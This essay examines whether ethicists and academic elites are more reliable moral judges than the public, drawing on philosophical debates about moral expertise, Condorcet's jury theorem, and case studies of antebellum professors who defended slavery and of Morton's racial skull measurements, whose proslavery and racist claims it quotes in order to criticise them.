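# Whether ethicists and academic elites judge moral questions more reliably than the public

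## What moral expertise would be and how it could be tested

Moral expertise would be the ability to judge moral questions correctly more often than other people do. Ethicists, the philosophers who specialize in ethics, have the most obvious claim to it, along with bioethicists, who work on moral questions in medicine and the life sciences and may have trained in another field. Professors, scientists and physicians in general have a looser claim. Their learning gives their moral opinions public authority, even when that learning has nothing to do with ethics.

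Both kinds of authority have had practical effects. Hospitals consult ethicists about individual patients, and governments appoint them to commissions. In the early twentieth century, American legislators acted on the views of scientists who favoured eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by controlling who has children. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, traces the modern unease about such authority to a tension within liberal democracies, which rely on experts to make policy but also expect citizens to hold different ideas of a good life and decide moral matters for themselves.

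If no moral answer is correct, nobody can be correct more often than anyone else, so there is no point in asking who is more reliable. Most of the dispute is between people who agree that some moral answers are better than others but disagree about whether study helps anyone find them.

### Singer's case and Archard's reply

Leading philosophers of the mid-twentieth century tended to deny that they had any moral expertise. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong. Peter Singer, then a lecturer at Oxford, attacked this view in *Moral Experts* (1972). In a later lecture at Oxford, Singer (2024) said that moral philosophy had changed startlingly since he arrived there in 1969.

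In 1972, Singer was arguing partly against Gilbert Ryle, who held that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it, so an honest man is not an expert in anything. Singer replied that honesty and charity are often simple on their own but not when they conflict, as when a wealthy man overpays you and you could either tell him or give the money to famine relief. Caring about doing right does not settle which to choose, and many well-meaning people in history have done harm.

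He then listed what a careful person would have to do to decide whether to eat meat. She would need facts about animals' capacity to suffer, methods of rearing and slaughter, human health, and the food supply. She would have to decide which of those facts matter, combine them with a basic moral position, and guard against letting her own liking for meat bias her conclusion. Because this is difficult, he argued, someone who is familiar with moral concepts and arguments and has ample time to gather information and think can "reasonably be expected" to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone without those advantages.

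This argument makes a strong case that moral expertise is possible, but a weaker one that ethicists have it. Singer offered an expectation and no data. Zoologists and farmers are more likely than philosophers to have the information in his example, and philosophical training doesn't obviously remove a taste for meat. A skilled arguer may even be better at defending what she already wanted to do. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) also objects to the appeal to time. If two people reach the same conclusions from the same starting points, the slower one is no more expert for having needed longer. Good cooks and chess players are quick. Time may help a person become an expert without being part of what expertise is.

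In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011), David Archard argued that modern moral philosophers treat even a developed theory as ultimately anchored in common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people know and use to run their lives. A philosopher whose theory implied that cruelty is fine, for example, would drop the theory. On this view, the public already has the evidence against which philosophers check their work, so it is odd for philosophers to claim a superior view of it. Archard considered this a better reason to doubt their expertise than some familiar ones, such as the supposed lack of objectivity in ethics. He did allow philosophers a limited expertise, since only they can develop a full set of moral judgments, but he argued on grounds of autonomy and democracy that they should not want anyone to defer to it.

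Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejected the common-sense argument outright. The argument at least has a gap, since two people can start from the same precepts and differ greatly in how well they apply them, just as two people who can both add may differ in how well they keep accounts. Cholbi allows for such differences. He says nearly everyone knows the moral presumptions against deceiving and injuring people, so an expert would have to know a good deal more. Archard's point also matters for historical cases, because if philosophers anchor their theories in the common sense of their own time, the theories are likely to contain any prejudice found in it.

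### Finding an expert, and taking an expert's word

Even if some people are better moral judges, laypeople still have to identify them, which Michael Cholbi calls the credentials problem. Laypeople who need an expert's answer to a hard moral question cannot check it, because anyone who could would hardly need the expert. In other fields, outsiders can judge experts by their results. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse came on the predicted day, but ethics has no comparable test. A philosopher's degrees and publications show that other philosophers think well of her, which is evidence of her moral judgment only if philosophers are good moral judges, and that is the question under dispute.

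In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) thinks the difficulty is real but smaller than it looks. She observes that people only need an adviser who is right about the question at hand, and that someone with relevant experience and good judgment may not be so hard to find. Her own objection concerns what she calls pure moral testimony, a verdict given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". This objection would apply even to an adviser of proven reliability.

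According to Hills, such a verdict cannot pass on moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. These abilities come with practice, as swimming does. They also matter to the worth of what a person does. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change because somebody told him it was right. She holds that his action is right but that he did not act for the reasons that make it right. In a later chapter, *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), she discusses a knowledgeable person who says that a rise in sales tax will bring in a certain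 sum. It makes sense to check that person's credentials and believe the claim. If the same person adds that the rise is morally wrong, Hills thinks the proper response is to ask why.

The main reply is that people take moral advice all the time and are right to. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) gives everyday examples. An engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. A schoolgirl cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a newcomer or bullying her, and asks someone outside the group. In each case the person asking has reason to distrust her own judgment, because her interests or loyalties are involved or because someone else has more practice with the distinction. Sliwa compares this to a junior doctor sensibly deferring to a colleague who has read more X-rays. Hills concedes that being told what to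 do may be the best option for people whose own judgment is poor or biased, though it falls short of the ideal.

This dispute doesn't settle whether ethicists judge moral questions more reliably than the public. If Hills is right, a citizen should hesitate to adopt a bioethicist's verdict on trust, but the bioethicist could still be right more often than the citizen. Sliwa's examples show that one person can judge a particular matter better than another, but they don't show that the better judge is usually the one with the doctorate. In her cases the advantage comes from distance or experience. She suggests, for example, that a student from a minority group may notice racism in a remark when her white classmates don't.

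### Strong and weak experts

Mintz-Woo distinguishes two abilities that these arguments tend to treat as one. A strong moral expert knows, or at least reliably believes, the correct moral position, and reliably infers practical conclusions from it and the relevant facts. A weak moral expert knows a range of positions that philosophers consider possibly correct and reliably infers what follows from each, without knowing which is true. The difference matches the one in logic between sound and valid arguments. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when the premises are also true.

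Given the premise that suffering counts equally whoever feels it, and the facts about how farms raise chickens, a weak expert can say what follows about eating chicken, whether that conclusion is new, and what a believer in animal rights would make of the same facts. Only a strong expert could also say that the premise is true.

Mintz-Woo claims only the weak kind of expertise for philosophers, for two reasons. First, a political scientist or a literary critic might reach the correct moral position as reliably as a philosopher, and if one profession did have better moral beliefs, we would have no generally reliable way to find out which. Second, if Hills and others are right about testimony, even a reliable list of moral truths would be of little use to the people who received it. He also notes that moral philosophers disagree widely among themselves despite having much the same information.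 He wants to find out how much a defender of philosophers can claim on pessimistic assumptions, and he does not present these points as proof that strong experts do not exist.

The weak claim is easier to support. Moral philosophers spend their careers learning about moral theories, and Mintz-Woo cites research by Prinzing and Vazquez in which studying philosophy was associated with stronger reasoning skills. Earlier evidence could not show whether philosophy trains good reasoners or attracts them, but he points out that his argument works either way. He therefore proposes that philosophers work out the implications of each theory, including the embarrassing ones, and publish them in a form the public can use. Readers would then judge each theory and its implications together, by their own values. For example, someone who rejects a theory because of one repellent implication may learn that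 all its rivals have the same implication.

Weak expertise would make a person's answers to moral questions somewhat more reliable, since a person who notices that her beliefs contradict each other learns that at least one is false. But valid reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. A professor who assumes that some people are fit only for servitude can defend slavery without making a logical error, and he may not notice that anything is wrong. Mintz-Woo remarks that arguing for a position he believes in feels the same to a weak expert as arguing for the truth feels to a strong expert.

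### Three tests and their weaknesses

Since the inside view cannot settle whether anyone has strong expertise, other evidence is needed, and there are three main ways to get it. The hindsight test scores past moral opinions by whether later, better-informed people still accept them. The stability test checks whether a person's moral judgments change with something irrelevant, such as the order of the questions. The conduct test checks whether people who study ethics act better than comparable people who do not.

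The hindsight test comes closest to measuring what matters, but it has the most serious flaw. It can only grade opinions from 1850 or 1920 against what people think now, so it assumes that present opinion is right, which is roughly what a test of moral opinion should establish. It cannot detect a mistake that the past and the present share. Professors who persuaded the next generation's public could score well whether or not they were right, and if today's ethicists decided which answers were correct, they would be grading their own predecessors.

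Choosing certain questions makes the test less circular. When today's public and today's ethicists agree almost unanimously, as they do that slavery was wrong, the answer key favours neither group. When an old opinion relied on factual claims that later research refuted, there is a reason to reject it besides modern disapproval. But a test limited to these questions can't cover the ones people still argue about, where an expert would be most useful.

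The stability test is attractive because it can be used without knowing the right answers. If a person condemns an act when she reads about it first but excuses it when she reads about it second, something other than the act's merits produced at least one of those verdicts. Failing the test is therefore evidence of unreliability, although it doesn't show which verdict was mistaken. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a person can be consistently wrong. A convinced slaveholder, for example, might have given the same answer in any order. Philosophers may also recognize a well-known thought experiment and repeat the answer they have already published. Psychologists have run such experiments on philosophers, and Mintz-Woo accepts that his colleagues are subject to bias even on their own topics. He suspects that the biases affect their moral verdicts more than their reasoning. That would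 preserve their claim to weak expertise but not to strong expertise, which requires getting moral verdicts right.

The objection to judging moral expertise by conduct is that people can know what is right without doing it. Cholbi reports that Julia Driver distinguishes people who are expert at judging moral questions, people who are expert at acting well, and people with insight into the nature of morality. He compares them to the fluent speaker, the grammarian and the poet, who are all experts in a language but need not be the same person. Similarly, a physician who smokes may still be right about smoking. Some philosophers insist that a real moral expert would be moved by her own judgments, and for them bad conduct would count directly against a claim to expertise. For anyone else, it is indirect evidence at best. Conduct is also difficult to use as a test because people who choose to study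 ethics may already have differed from their neighbours, so any gap in behaviour could predate their studies.

All three tests need a comparison group. Mintz-Woo calls expertise essentially comparative. A list of experts' moral errors, such as professors' defenses of atrocities, shows that experts are fallible, but not whether they are more or less reliable than the public. If ethicists misjudged ten of twenty questions, they would be more reliable than the public if it misjudged fourteen of the same questions, and less reliable if it misjudged six.

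A list that includes only experts' errors is biased against experts. They score zero on it by construction, so the public can only match or beat them. A fair comparison would also include the questions that experts got right, and would pair each expert opinion with a record of what other people thought at the time. That record is often poor. Before opinion polling, it consists of votes, petitions and jury verdicts, all of which left out part of the population, often the people with the most at stake.

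Cholbi allows that a person may be a reliable guide to the ethics of war and no better than average on anything else, so we shouldn't expect a single verdict to cover every moral question. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* offers several hypotheses about what a conditional view of philosophers' expertise could look like, but the matter needs more empirical research.

### Majorities, small groups and shared prejudice

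Finding that the average ethicist judges better than the average citizen would not show that a committee of ethicists judges better than the citizenry, because groups can be more reliable than their members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, demonstrated this in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his result in modern form. People vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each person has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and whether one person is right is statistically independent of whether the others are, then the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

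The figures come from the binomial formula. In a group of *n* people, where *n* is odd, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*, where *p* is each person's chance of being right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. For nine experts who are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine of them are right add up to about 90%. For 1,001 members of the public who are each right 55% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is about 551, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer votes are correct, which is more than three standard deviations below the expected number, so the crowd is right about 99.9% of the time.

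| Group size | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 70% | about 90% |
| 1,001 | 55% | about 99.9% |
| 9 | 45% | about 38% |
| 1,001 | 45% | less than 0.1% |

A large crowd of mediocre judges can therefore beat a small panel of good ones. If each person is right 55% of the time, roughly 165 independent people are enough to match the nine experts. But the crowd has this advantage only if its members are right more than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the crowd is almost always wrong, and wrong far more often than a small group of equally poor judges. Nobody has measured these percentages for moral questions, and where most people have absorbed a prejudice, there is no reason to assume that they exceed 50%. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* mentions an argument that such incompetence cannot last, since a voter who learned that she was usually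 wrong could simply reverse her answers. But on moral questions she has no reliable way to learn this, which is the credentials problem.

Independence is the more fragile assumption, because votes can be correlated even when ballots are secret and voters have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that push many votes the same way, including shared evidence, concepts and language. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security recording. A thousand jurors would be no more likely than twelve to judge him correctly, because the same recording misleads them all. A false belief about a group of people, taught in a society's schools and churches, misleads moral judgment in the same way.

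Suppose, for illustration, that on one question in five, a prejudice common to the whole society cuts everyone's chance of being right to 30%, experts included. On the other four, the public is right 61.25% of the time and the experts 80%, which keeps their overall averages at 55% and 70%. The crowd of 1,001 now gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the prejudiced ones wrong, for a total of about 80%. The nine experts also get about 80% right, so the crowd loses its lead, and adding a million voters would not restore it. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more general result, that if people are competent on most questions and misled on some, larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off below certainty.

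If everyone in each group thinks exactly alike, the order reverses, because each group is then only as reliable as a single member. The crowd of a thousand is right 55% of the time and the panel 70%. The comparison therefore depends on how much the members' errors overlap as well as how reliable each member is. Nine professors who read the same books under the same teachers may be little more reliable than one professor, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

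The two groups can also influence each other's judgments. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader and otherwise judges independently. A large crowd stays reliable only if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the chance that a voter judging independently is right. If *p* is 55%, the limit is about 9%. Above that limit, a very large crowd is right exactly when the leader is. If the public copied its moral opinions from professors, ministers or physicians even that often, its agreement with them adds almost nothing to the evidence that they were right.

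## College professors who defended American slavery, 1832 to 1861

In the thirty years before the Civil War, some American college professors argued in print and in class that slavery was right. Other professors, in the northern states and in Britain, taught the opposite from much the same books. Ordinary people were also divided over slavery.

### Thomas Dew and the Virginia debate

In August 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, led a revolt in Southampton County, Virginia, in which more than 60 people died. The following January the state legislature openly debated abolishing slavery, which no southern legislature had done before. According to *The January 1832 Debate on Slavery in Virginia*, citizens of every class crowded into Richmond for two weeks to listen. The encyclopedia entry *Dew, Thomas Roderick* describes a serious split between the western part of the state, which had few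 slaves, and the rest. The legislature did not abolish slavery, and Governor John Floyd asked Thomas Roderick Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, to write something to calm people down.

Dew was twenty-nine and better known to many of his contemporaries for his economics. According to Mansfield's *Thomas Roderick Dew*, his essay *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature of 1831 and 1832* was his only public statement on slavery. Some legislators had wanted the state to pay for gradual emancipation and then deport the people it freed. Dew replied that they exaggerated the dangers of slavery, that it had real benefits, and that any scheme to send freed slaves to Africa would fail. According to World History Encyclopedia's *T. R. Dew's A Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature*, he also predicted that freed people would not know how to earn a living and would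 turn to crime, and he compared whites' duty towards them to parents' duty towards wayward children. He claimed that slaves were happy. In a passage in *Selections from an American History Collection*, he wrote that "a merrier being does not exist on the face of the globe" and asked why anyone should disturb this contentment with a desire for liberty that the slave could not understand.

Dew's defense of slavery consists mostly of factual claims and predictions, with very little moral theory. He may well have been right that Virginia could not deport its whole enslaved population. But that objection still leaves open freeing people and letting them stay, which he could rule out only by predicting a crime wave. He made the claim about happiness within about a year of the bloodiest slave revolt in the country's history. If slaves could not comprehend liberty, white Virginians had no reason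 to be so frightened of their wanting it.

Southern writers reprinted the essay in 1852 in a collection called *The Pro-Slavery Argument*, according to House Divided. The historian Drew Gilpin Faust (1979), in *A Southern Stewardship*, calls the essay the first famous "positive good" argument, meaning one that presents slavery as a benefit rather than an evil the South could not escape.

### William A. Smith's argument

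William A. Smith was president of Randolph-Macon College in Virginia and its professor of moral and intellectual philosophy. He thought the textbook for his course in moral science, as American colleges then called ethics, was giving students a fatally wrong idea of slavery, so he substituted his own lectures. In *Lectures on the Philosophy and Practice of Slavery* (1856), he tried to prove that slavery was right in principle as well as in practice. The text, reproduced by Documenting the American South (2000), is long and repetitive, but its main argument has seven steps.

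1. If the principle behind an institution is wrong, the institution is always wrong. If the principle is right, the institution is right wherever circumstances call for it.
2. The principle of slavery is "submission or subjection to control by the will of another".
3. Every government controls people against their will, so every government contains the principle of slavery.
4. Government is necessary and God has approved it, so the principle cannot be wrong in itself.
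5. Nobody has a right to do wrong. People acquire the right to govern themselves by developing the mind and conscience to use it well. Until then, like children, they have a right to be strictly controlled.
6. Black Americans as a group have not reached that point. Because they cannot merge with the white population through marriage, they need a separate and subordinate government.
7. Domestic slavery is a cheaper and more comfortable form of such government than military rule, so it is right.

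Smith deliberately shared the first step of his argument with the abolitionists. He rejected the common southern view that slavery was wrong in the abstract but unavoidable for the South, because he did not believe that God would force anyone to sin. He also disputed the claim, made by some scientists of the time, that Black people were inferior by nature. He attributed their supposed inferiority to what he called ages of barbarism in Africa.

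Smith's opponents relied heavily on the golden rule, arguing that no master would want to be a slave. Smith answered that no child wants discipline and no convict wants prison, so the rule must mean that we should treat others as we would have a *right* to demand in their place. The objection is reasonable, and Kant had made much the same point about a criminal and his judge. But Smith's reading leaves open what a slave has a right to demand, so his defense of slavery depends entirely on the later steps of his argument.

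### Where the argument fails

The second step is the weakest. Slavery involves control by another person's will, but so does paying taxes. An American slave was also property. His owner could sell him, keep what he earned, and own his children or sell them away from him. Abolitionists had never denied that governments may control people, and a government's right to control people does not show that anyone may own a person.

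Smith quoted two writers who had drawn this distinction. William Ellery Channing, a Unitarian minister in Boston, wrote that the very idea of a slave is that he "belongs to another". William Whewell, a Cambridge professor of moral philosophy, wrote that slavery turns a person into a thing. Smith called this a caricature. He said that slaves were responsible for their actions under both scripture and the law, and that a master had a right only to a slave's time and labour. Yet earlier in the same lecture he had cited the commandment against coveting a neighbour's servants as protecting "the right of property in slaves". He had also cited a passage in Leviticus that lets owners leave foreign slaves to their children.

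The comparison with children fails on Smith's own account of childhood. He wrote that parents must loosen their control as the child's mind develops, and that an uncivilized people has a natural right to reasonable efforts to improve its condition. Southern slavery held people for life, however much they developed, and since 1831 Virginia had outlawed gatherings to teach Black people to read. Smith conceded that many free Black people, and some slaves, were probably fit to govern themselves. He wrote that he had "an interest in a slave" who was "no doubt in the moral condition of freedom". By the fifth step of the argument, that man had earned his liberty. Smith had pressed him to go to Liberia, the West African settlement for free Black Americans, but would not free him in Virginia, citing his duty to the man and to the community.

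Smith argued that Black Americans as a group were unfit for freedom. He pointed out that free Black people in Virginia were poor, and claimed that they often lived by petty theft. He said that owners who let their slaves farm on their own account had always had to take back control, and that Liberia had done well with volunteers but badly when owners freed whole plantations and sent everyone. But he admitted that white society held back free Black people who were rising by denying them social equality, and he said that in the North it barred them from office and most livelihoods. Their poverty was therefore weak evidence of what they could do.

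Smith's main evidence was the opinion of white Southerners, whom he called "the only competent judges in this matter", although English lawyers had insisted for more than two centuries that nobody may be judge in his own cause. He considered the objection that Southerners had too great an interest in the answer and rejected it as untrue and offensive. He argued similarly at the start of the lectures that the piety of so many slaveholders was enough to refute the charge that they were living in sin.

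Smith treated opinion very differently when it went against him. He acknowledged that most Americans thought slavery wrong in principle and called this "a kind of national belief". He argued that the belief must be false, because a moral truth honestly held always changes practice in the end, and slavery had only become more firmly established. Yet elsewhere in the book he taught that fallen human beings constantly let appetite overrule conscience. That would explain why slavery grew even if it was wrong, especially since, as he noted, slave labour had enriched the North too.

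Smith also answered the charge that slavery began in theft. He replied that most English land titles began in theft too, after the Norman Conquest. He argued that an existing arrangement becomes right when nobody can undo the original wrong without doing greater injury to everyone concerned. He excused the landowner partly because no one with an earlier claim to the land was left. That reason did not apply to slavery, because the enslaved people, who had an earlier claim to themselves than their owners did, were still there, as were their children.

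None of these criticisms depends on modern knowledge, and Smith's students could have made most of them from the lectures alone. A weak moral expert, in Mintz-Woo's sense, reasons reliably from premises that may be wrong. Smith, a professor of moral philosophy, did not meet even that standard on slavery.

### How common such views were among professors

Nobody surveyed the faculties, and the surviving evidence is mixed. Smith complained that northern professors taught students that slavery was wrong, while southern professors generally kept silent or accepted the textbook's doctrine but argued that slavery was necessary. He had a motive to exaggerate, since he was offering a replacement for the textbook. Even so, his complaint suggests that as late as 1856 a full defence of slavery was not yet routine in southern classrooms.

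Emory College, a Methodist school in Georgia, taught proslavery thought. *‘The Delicacy of the Subject’* (Jamieson, 2011) draws on lectures, diaries, letters and tracts to study the college from 1834 to 1861. Jamieson found proslavery lectures and textbooks there on the eve of the Civil War, partly from the writings of William Sasnett, who taught moral philosophy, and the diary of a student, George Wren. Augustus Longstreet, Emory's second president, published two proslavery tracts in the 1840s. He argued that the Bible permitted slavery, that it was a positive good, and that masters looked after their slaves. Jamieson concludes that Emory's teaching developed in parallel with proslavery thought across the South. The number of church colleges like Emory in the South grew from one in 1820 to more than thirty-eight by 1860.

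Faust found that most of the defenders were professors, ministers, writers and journalists who were not among the largest slaveholders. They felt that the South undervalued people like them, and hoped that a learned defence of slavery would win them respect. Many knew one another before they took up the subject. Dew was a close friend of his colleague Nathaniel Beverley Tucker, for example, and Tucker corresponded regularly with at least five other prominent defenders. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

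Faust also cites a study by Larry Tise that lists 275 people, northern and southern, who defended slavery between 1701 and 1865. The list shows that the defence was never purely southern, but we can't calculate what share of ministers and professors defended slavery without knowing how many stayed silent or disagreed. Silence is also hard to interpret where speaking was risky. In 1856 the University of North Carolina dismissed Benjamin Hedrick, a chemistry professor, after he let it be known that he supported the antislavery candidate for president. Southern professors probably agreed less in private than they did in public.

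According to Faust, slavery's defenders worked from moral and philosophical assumptions that educated Americans shared in the North and the South. Smith, for example, drew on his northern rival Francis Wayland, whose textbook he was trying to displace. Wayland had said that the best government for a people is the best that its moral condition allows, and that a people ruled by passion may need a despotism. Smith accepted this premise, added his claims about Black Americans, and concluded that slavery was the government they needed.

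### Professors who taught that slavery was wrong

Wayland was a Baptist minister and president of Brown University in Rhode Island. His *Elements of Moral Science* (1835) became a standard text in both northern and southern colleges. He held that people differ in condition but have an equal right to use the advantages God has given them, and that slavery violates this right. He also thought that slavery was flatly contrary to the gospel and would end at once if people obeyed the golden rule.

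Wayland called the southern claim that slaves could not govern themselves a question of fact outside moral philosophy. Smith accused him of evasion, and he was partly right, since the southern case rested on that claim. But Wayland's principle that everyone has an equal right to use whatever abilities he has largely answers the claim, because it entitles even a person with modest abilities to use them for himself.

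In Britain, William Paley had condemned the slave trade fifty years earlier in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), which grew out of his Cambridge lectures and soon became a textbook there. He accepted that slavery could lawfully follow from crime, debt or capture in war, and he wanted emancipation to be gradual. But he denied that such grounds could justify the trade in Africans or the powers that colonial law gave to masters. He also answered an argument that Smith would later make at length, that Jesus lived among slaveholders and never condemned them. Paley wrote that Christianity left civil institutions alone so that it could spread to every nation, and that its silence about a law did not mean the law was just.

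Also in 1785, Peter Peckard, the vice-chancellor of Cambridge, set a Latin prize essay on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a student who had already won one prize and wanted another, knew almost nothing about the subject and was horrified by what he read about the trade. He won, and on his way to London afterwards he decided that if the essay was true, somebody had to end the trade's abuses. He spent much of his life collecting evidence from ships and sailors, and in 1787 he helped to found the committee that organized the British campaign against the trade. In Clarkson's case, academic study of a moral question led to moral action, as defenders of such study hope it will.

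### What the public thought

The British public joined that campaign in large numbers. Parliament received about a hundred petitions against the slave trade in 1788 and more than 500 in 1792, the latter with about 400,000 signatures. More than 10,000 people in Manchester signed in the first campaign, even though the city profited from selling cotton goods to the African trade. Petitions are an imperfect measure of public opinion, because few women signed, organizers collected names where they expected support, and the petitions asked for an end to the trade, not to slavery itself. The petitions were also not independent of the academics, since Clarkson toured the country with his evidence. Still, hundreds of thousands of ordinary Britons had condemned the trade forty years before Dew defended slavery.

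White Northerners are harder to classify. Smith, who had no reason to flatter them, thought that practically everyone in the free states believed slavery was wrong. But many hated abolitionists. In 1835 a Boston mob dragged the editor William Lloyd Garrison through the streets with a rope around him. Two years later a mob in Alton, Illinois, killed another antislavery editor, Elijah Lovejoy, and in 1838 rioters burned down a hall that abolitionists had just built in Philadelphia. Disapproving of slavery also didn't mean welcoming free Black people. In 1851 Indiana's voters voted by more than five to one for a constitutional ban on Black people settling in the state. A poll asking whether slavery was wrong in principle would probably have made the northern public look much better than a poll asking what to do about it.

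All these measures left out enslaved people. By 1860 there were nearly four million of them, about a third of the population of the slave states. When Smith appealed to the "concurrent opinion of the Southern people", he was not counting them. They could not vote or petition with any effect, and no one polled them, but they left other evidence of their views. Thousands ran away, and some rebelled. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that people who took slaves' singing as proof of their happiness were badly mistaken, because slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Smith himself reported that many white Southerners lived in "a constant state of feverish excitement" about insurrection, which is hard to reconcile with Dew's description of slaves as cheerful.

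### Learning, material interest and region

Professors' conclusions about slavery seem to have depended more on where they lived than on their learning. Wayland and Smith were both ministers and college presidents, taught the same subject and appealed to the same Bible, but Wayland, in Rhode Island, opposed slavery and Smith, in Virginia, defended it. Region also divided people who had the same religion. In 1780 American Methodist preachers declared slavery "contrary to the laws of God, man, and nature". The evangelical churches came to accept it as they grew in the South, which Jamieson attributes to their wanting converts and a place in respectable southern society. In 1844 the Methodists split along sectional lines. Virginia's legislature was also divided, between the districts with few slaves and the districts with many.

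Personal wealth in slaves is a weaker predictor of which professors defended slavery. Dew came from an affluent family, but if Faust is right, most of the defenders were not great planters, and they stood to gain status among their neighbours. Professors also depended on southern parents, churches and legislatures for their students and salaries. For example, Francis Lieber, a German-born political philosopher, owned slaves and kept his objections to slavery largely private while he taught at South Carolina College. After he moved to Columbia College in New York, he openly supported the Union and emancipation.

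Region did not determine everyone's position. Tise's list includes Northerners, and Hedrick was a native North Carolinian. No one has compared educated and uneducated people within each region in a way that would isolate the effect of education. The limited evidence suggests that this effect was small compared with that of region, and that a southern education could give people better arguments for the local view.

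Moral science may even have done harm. Smith wrote that many religious people in the South feared that slavery was wrong, and that some had left their home states because of it. He may have overstated their number, since Faust found few signs of guilt in planters' private papers, though planters were only part of the white population. The people Smith described had reached the right answer, or come close to it, without the help of moral science, and he published his lectures partly to persuade them that slavery was right.

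## Scientists on racial hierarchy and philosophers on colonial rule

William Smith denied that Black Americans were inferior by nature. Some of the best-known scientists in the United States thought they were, and had measurements that seemed to prove it. Most of the measurements came from Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician and president of the city's Academy of Natural Sciences, who collected nearly 1,000 human skulls.

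### Morton's skulls and the theory of separate origins

For *Crania Americana* (1839), Morton and an assistant estimated brain size by filling skulls with white pepper seed and measuring the seed's volume. He then sorted the skulls into five races and calculated an average for each. Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues report in *The Mismeasure of Science* (2011) that the averages ran from 87 cubic inches for Caucasians down to 78 for "Ethiopians", his word for Africans. Seed gave inconsistent readings, so Morton later switched to lead shot and did all the measuring himself. In his last catalogue (1849), Caucasians still had the highest average, at 92 cubic inches, but Africans, at 83, now ranked above Native Americans, at 79.

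In *Crania Aegyptiaca* (1844), Morton argued from ancient Egyptian skulls and monuments that the races already looked then as they did in his own time. Most educated people still thought that humanity was about six thousand years old, which left little time for one family to have turned into several races. Morton came to believe that the races were separate species with separate origins, a theory known as polygenism. Naturalists usually put animals in the same species if they could produce fertile offspring together, as people of different races can, so he spent some of his last years collecting examples of fertile hybrids between species.

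Louis Agassiz, a Swiss naturalist who became a professor at Harvard, gave the theory much of its prestige. He saw Morton's collection soon after he reached America in 1846. In 1850 he argued that God had created different kinds of people in different regions, each with its own plants and animals, and he insisted that this had nothing to do with slavery. Josiah Nott, a slave-owning surgeon in Mobile, Alabama, was less cautious and claimed that Black people reached their greatest physical and moral perfection in slavery. In 1854 Nott and George Gliddon, who had supplied Morton with Egyptian skulls, published *Types of Mankind*, a long defence of polygenism with a chapter by Agassiz.

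Politicians and journalists found the theory useful. In 1844, Gliddon brought Morton's work to the attention of John C. Calhoun, who was then Secretary of State and was defending slavery to the British government. Douglass, in *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered* (1854), quoted a passage from the Richmond *Examiner*. Its editors admitted that if Black people had the same right to liberty as whites, enslaving them was robbery. But they claimed that Black people had no such right, because they were not men.

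But slavery did not depend on polygenism, and many defenders of slavery disliked the theory because it contradicted Genesis. John Bachman, a Lutheran pastor and naturalist in Charleston who owned slaves, published a book in 1850 arguing that all humans belong to one species.

### Did Morton mismeasure the skulls?

In 1978 Stephen Jay Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist, argued in the journal *Science* that Morton had unconsciously skewed his figures. Gould compared Morton's seed averages with the later shot averages, without measuring any skulls himself, and estimated that the switch to shot had raised the African average by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American average by 2.2 and the Caucasian average by 1.8. Because seed packs down under pressure and shot does not, he suspected that Morton had filled African skulls loosely and pushed extra seed into Caucasian ones without realizing it.

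Lewis and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacity Morton had published, and found that he had clearly mismeasured only seven. The three he overestimated most came from an Egyptian whom he classed as "Negro", a Seminole and an African, which is the opposite of what a biased measurer would produce. The *New York Times* reported that the study had debunked Gould.

The remeasurement tested Morton's shot measurements, which Gould never disputed. Weisberg and Paul (2016) point out in *Morton, Gould, and Bias* that Gould's argument required those measurements to be accurate, since he used them as the standard for judging Morton's seed measurements. The journal invited Lewis and colleagues to respond, but they declined, saying that their original paper covered the issues.

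That left the seed measurements. In *Gould on Morton, Redux*, Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015) drew random sets of 18 from the Native American skulls, which Morton had measured with both seed and shot. The average rose by more than five cubic inches from seed to shot in far less than 1% of the draws, so random error alone is a poor explanation of the African figure. A better explanation is that Morton measured different sets of skulls. He had borrowed many skulls for his first book and did not measure them again, so Gould was comparing a seed average for 29 African skulls with a shot average for about 18 of them.

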